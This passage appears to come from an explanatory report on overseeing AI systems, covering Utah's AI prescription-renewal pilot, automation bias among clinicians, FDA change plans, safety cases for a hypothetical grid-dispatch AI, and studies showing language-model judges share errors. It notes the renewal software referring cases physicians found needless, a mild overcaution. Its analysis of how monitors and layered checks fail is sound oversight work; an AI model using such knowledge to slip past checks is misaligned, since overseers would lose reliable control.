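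Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out each renewal:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database for a newer dose or schedule.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests.
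4. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The original list had 191 drugs and left out controlled substances, such as opioids. It also excluded ADHD medicines and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. The published list included two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. A wrong decision about either can cause a stroke or serious bleeding.

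Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened this rule to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines, as well as state approval, before the software can act alone. The table compares these terms with those for a newer Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes creams. The Nolla case numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

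| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 in each medicine group | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Spot checks after that | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | Measured, but the agreement sets no figure | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

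By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a dangerous error would show only that the rate is below 1.2%. If the software then handled 100,000 renewals a year, up to 1,200 could be dangerous. Another 1,000 reviews without a dangerous error would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%, but those reviews would take place after the patients had received their drugs. A group may also contain many medicines. The list has more than 30 heart and circulation drugs, so 250 reviews could include many common blood pressure pills and hardly any of the riskier drugs.

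In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each of those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the published figure of 97% counts every case in which either the first or a second physician agreed. This is a lenient test, because if each physician independently had a 30% chance of approving an unsafe renewal, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of the two would approve it. Physicians thought 31% of the cases the software referred to them did not need referral, which is the safer way to err.

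Through September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to figures in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In 13 renewals, two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of them. The state reported no serious incidents in the first three months, and its status report on the pilot rated the disagreements up to then as minor to moderate at worst. But if the software renewed 10,000 prescriptions alone at the same 2% rate, about 200 would be unsuitable, and a spot check of 5% of the renewals would find about ten of them.

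Physicians who disagreed with the AI usually wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Critics in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the software can see a patient's test results or doctor's notes. If it can't, a patient who forgets to mention failing kidneys may pass every rule. A reviewer who sees only what the AI collected may miss the problem too, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI catches such problems. In May, Utah's AI office published a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether to require access to patients' records.

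In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which the state had not consulted, asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That reason was sound for the first phase but will not apply once the second begins. The pilot was still in the first phase in August. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals. The agreement's first year ended in October, and the state then had to decide whether to extend it. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open, with ten volunteer clinicians checking the company's figures for the state.

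### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Advice and reviewed action both depend on a clinician noticing when the AI is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by asking 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians the part of the X-ray the model had relied on did not reliably help, even when that part had nothing to do with the disease.

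Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Training in how to use AI may not be enough to prevent such errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%.

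These were test cases, and a doctor with a real patient can order further tests. The planted errors were also far more common than a good product's errors would be. This may make the results too optimistic, since people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

Clinicians may also lose skill when they use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, their doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28% before. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that switches off a faulty system will have to rely on clinicians who are less skilled than they were before it was introduced.

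### Changing the order of work

Many of these errors arise because the clinician sees the AI's answer before forming a view, and a hospital can change that order. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong. Answering first therefore reduces the harm from bad advice but also loses some of the benefit of good advice.

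Another arrangement has radiologists judge each case without seeing the AI's result, so a wrong all-clear from the AI cannot reassure them. In a Swedish screening study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram this way, and any mammogram that the software scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone.

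German screening centres gave AI a smaller role, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* evaluated in 463,094 women. If a radiologist marked a mammogram as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. These 3,959 prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 19 prompts. Centres found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's.

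This second look catches a radiologist's mistakes, but not cancers that the software also misses. The German software labelled many mammograms as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among these, but nobody knows how many more they would have found without the label.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A hospital that has tested one version of a product may soon be using another. In the comparison of Transpara versions, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, against 87.1% for the older one, which MASAI used. The newer version did no better on interval cancers. A developer would want to release such an update quickly, but a regulator would want to know that it had not made anything worse.

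In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. Since December 2022 the law has allowed a shortcut called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 asks for three parts:

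1. A description of the planned changes, including whether every hospital will get the same update.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, with the data, the performance required and the steps for releasing the update or withholding it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The manufacturer may then make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan, such as extending a tool for adults to children, needs a new submission.

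A plan for retraining medical software guards against rare failures only if it sets separate requirements for them. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its mammography software for a new scanner if the new version still finds at least 88% of 1,000 stored cancers. The present version finds 90%. If ten of the 1,000 are a rare type of tumour, the new version could miss all ten and still pass.

Utah's renewal software has no such plan from the FDA, which has signalled that it does not intend to step in, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. That would probably help patients who wait for no good reason. But the 250 reviews in each group would then have tested a more cautious system than the one acting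 alone, unless the state restarted the count after the change.

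## Combining safeguards in a safety case

An operator who has restricted an AI, checked its actions, tested it and widened its use in stages still has to decide whether these safeguards are enough. A safety case is a written argument prepared for that decision. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer usually writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

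Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed fixed design rules, and critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking through the dangers of its own plant. A safety case therefore has to argue for an outcome, such as a low rate of blackouts, using the developer's tests only as evidence.

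### A case for an AI that runs a grid

Suppose an AI decides every five minutes how much each power station on a regional grid generates. Severe harm here means a regional blackout. The AI makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and perhaps 1,000 of them come when the grid is so heavily loaded that a bad decision could black out the region. The figures in this example are invented.

The objective is that the AI causes a regional blackout less than once in 10,000 years. The scope is one region in ordinary weather. In a storm, or when sensors fail, the older dispatch software takes over. Two programs from different suppliers simulate the effect of each of the AI's decisions, and both must approve it.

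| Claim | Evidence | What would withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can set generator output and nothing else | Engineers try every route from its computer to the switches and relays | Any other command from the AI reaches the grid |
| At most 1 in 1,000 of its decisions on a heavily loaded grid are dangerous | Searches for rare failures, replays of past years, silent running | Four dangerous decisions in a year |
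| Each check misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous decisions | Simulated dangerous decisions | Either check misses one |
| Both checks miss the same dangerous decision less than once in 10,000 | The same simulations | Either check misses one |
| The older software can take over in time | Monthly drills | A failed drill |

The opening formula combines the claims. If the AI makes a thousand risky decisions a year and 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous, it makes one dangerous decision a year, so the objective holds if fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous decisions get past both checks. The AI is deployed in stages so that the evidence can be gathered safely. It first runs silently, then controls the grid on quiet nights, and then on heavily loaded days, with a revised safety case at each stage. By the rule of three, supporting the second claim, that 1 in 1,000 risky decisions is dangerous, would take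 three years of silent running without a dangerous decision, unless replays of past years provide some of the evidence.

The operator should decide what goes in the last column before the AI takes control. Waymo did not do this for closed lanes when it returned to freeways in June. If the AI makes one dangerous decision a year on average, the chance of four or more in a year is about 2%. If both checks are as good as claimed, one or the other should miss a dangerous decision about once in 500 years, so a single miss is strong evidence that the safety case is wrong, even if the other check caught the decision and nobody lost power.

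### Why multiplying layers can mislead

If each check misses 1 dangerous decision in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same one once in a million. But suppose both programs read the capacity of each line from the same database. One outdated figure, for a line that needs maintenance, will then mislead both. Engineers call this a common cause failure. If f is the failure rate of each check and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then

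chance that both fail = βf + ((1 − β)f)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 60% | about 1 in 1,700 |

If only 5% of failures have a common cause (β = 5%), a joint failure becomes about 50 times as likely. With one dangerous decision a year, the system misses the objective of one blackout in 10,000 years once β passes about 10%. Making both checks ten times more reliable would then cut joint failures only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the checks were independent. A third program that reads the same database would not catch the wrong figure. Sensors on the lines would help, because they don't rely on the database.

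Engineers can estimate β by simulating dangerous decisions and counting how many of the first check's misses the second check also misses. If the second check catches 30 out of 30, β is probably below 10%. Collecting 30 misses takes about 30,000 simulated dangerous decisions, which is easy on a computer but would take 30,000 years on the grid. However, two checks with a true β of 5% have only about a one in five chance of passing that test, so it would be better to collect several hundred misses and count the shared ones. The engineers also have to put errors into the simulated database on purpose, or the simulation will leave out the most important cause of shared misses.

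The AI and its checks can depend on each other too. Bishop and colleagues point out that a safety monitor can't be assessed separately from the particular vehicle it monitors. Suppose one version of the dispatch AI makes 100 dangerous decisions in testing and a check misses one of them. The next version makes only ten, including the one the check misses. The AI's error rate has fallen tenfold, but the check's miss rate has risen from 1% to 10%, so the grid is no safer. A safety case that combined the new error rate with the old miss rate would wrongly show a tenfold improvement.

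### When one model checks another

Common causes are a particular problem when the checks are language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, this means a second model repeats about six in ten of the first one's mistakes, as in the last row of the table above.

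The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from weaker open models, with a correlation of about 0.2, were equivalent to 3.5.

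Other studies have also found that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model that marked other models' work also overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with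 the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding a second model as a reviewer can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors, and planted errors may also be easier for a model to spot than its own mistakes.

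*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote 48 versions, using many models and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

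Many of the shared failures came from one passage in the specification. It asked for the smallest circle around three points, but agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that errors in the specification pass every check made against it. So the person who needs the system should review the specification, regardless of which models do the rest of the work.

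Knowing who made two models may not reveal whether they differ in ways that matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit similarities between their texts. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, though the link was modest after allowing for ability and meaning. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared few errors with weaker open models. Mixing the two groups doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a vote among the three frontier models alone was still slightly more accurate.

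These tests use questions that models often get wrong, so operators should not assume that the figure of six in ten holds for a grid or a database. But the tests do make it unreasonable to multiply two language models' miss rates as if they were independent. An operator should measure how many of the first model's own dangerous mistakes the second one catches, and claim no more than that. The rest of the case should rely on safeguards that fail for other reasons, such as a physical simulation, a sensor or a delay before deletion.

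### How different industries decide

Regulators differ in how much they ask developers to prove. For software, Western civil aviation regulators rely on good development practice, as set out in the DO-178C standard, and not on a failure rate. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, as Bishop and colleagues explain, asks for two separate lines of argument, one about how well the developer built the system ("production excellence") and one based on independent measures to build confidence, including statistical testing. For self-driving cars, the American standard UL 4600 calls for a safety case that the developer keeps updating with experience from the road.

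Each approach depends on its setting. Aviation's rules work for software in which engineers can trace every function to a written requirement. The nuclear regulator can ask for statistical tests because a single protection system usually has to meet only a moderate failure-rate target. Cars on public roads encounter situations that nobody listed in advance, so a safety case written before release will be incomplete. Carmakers also use narrower standards, which Salako and Muhammad compare: ISO 26262 for faulty components, ISO 21448 for functions that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI.

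Machine learning fits aviation's approach badly. Programmers do not write the rules that a trained model follows, so engineers cannot trace its behaviour to requirements line by line. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, regulators also have to assess the training data and the limits of what the model learned. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work under human oversight. By September 2026 the comment period had closed but the agency had not yet responded, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

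Rules for more autonomous systems are further off. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance on systems that may operate with no person present, and took comments until August. Meanwhile the agency approves systems case by case, attaching special conditions based on earlier guidance to its certification projects. Standards bodies have been working on machine learning in aircraft since 2019, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish a standard in June 2026.

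EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if something else fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible for a calculation that can be repeated by a different method. If the verifier is another language model, the measurements above give good reason to doubt that the verification is independent, because the two models may share errors.

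The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding considerations for AI in 2024. Britain's two lines of argument could accommodate machine learning, but the first would be weak because good engineering practice for trained models is still developing. The case would have to rely more on statistical testing, which is realistic only for functions with modest targets. For the grid example, the European Union has adopted the delay to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2025. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's duties for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027.

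### False comfort and how to look for doubts

In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The fleet's safety case had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The inquiry also criticised the independent adviser for not doing its job properly.

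Critics fear that safety cases are generally prone to confirmation bias, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to notice supporting evidence. Buhl and colleagues cite several critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argue that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Most practitioners think they work, but practitioners also thought well of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, which turned out to be flawed.

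Independent review is the usual remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, agree that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but note that they tend to arrive late and only from time to time. They want developers to look for doubts at every step, beginning with the question of whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss compares the probability of evidence e if a claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

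(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A score near 0 means that the evidence barely supports the claim, and a score near 1 means that it strongly supports it. Suppose the grid operator offers a year without a blackout as evidence. Such a year is almost certain if the objective is met, but it still has a 95% chance if the AI causes a blackout every 20 years, so the score is only 0.025. Now suppose the second check catches all 30 of the dangerous decisions that the first one missed. That has a 21% chance if 5% of failures have a common cause and about a 0.1% chance if 20% do, so the score is 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements over exact numbers, but even a rough judgement would show that a year without a blackout is weak evidence.

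They also ask developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why the case might fail. Some undercut the evidence, for example when the tests used an earlier version of the AI. Others contradict a claim directly. For each defeater, the developer shows that it is mistaken, changes the system or the case, or openly accepts the remaining doubt. The method doesn't cover defeaters that nobody thinks of, and a developer under pressure to launch may accept too many of those it does record.

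The strongest version of this is a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. The grid operator could have a separate team write it, with access to the logs and no stake in the launch date. The team might start by asking who updates the line capacities, how often they forget, and whether the control room has any way to detect a missed update.
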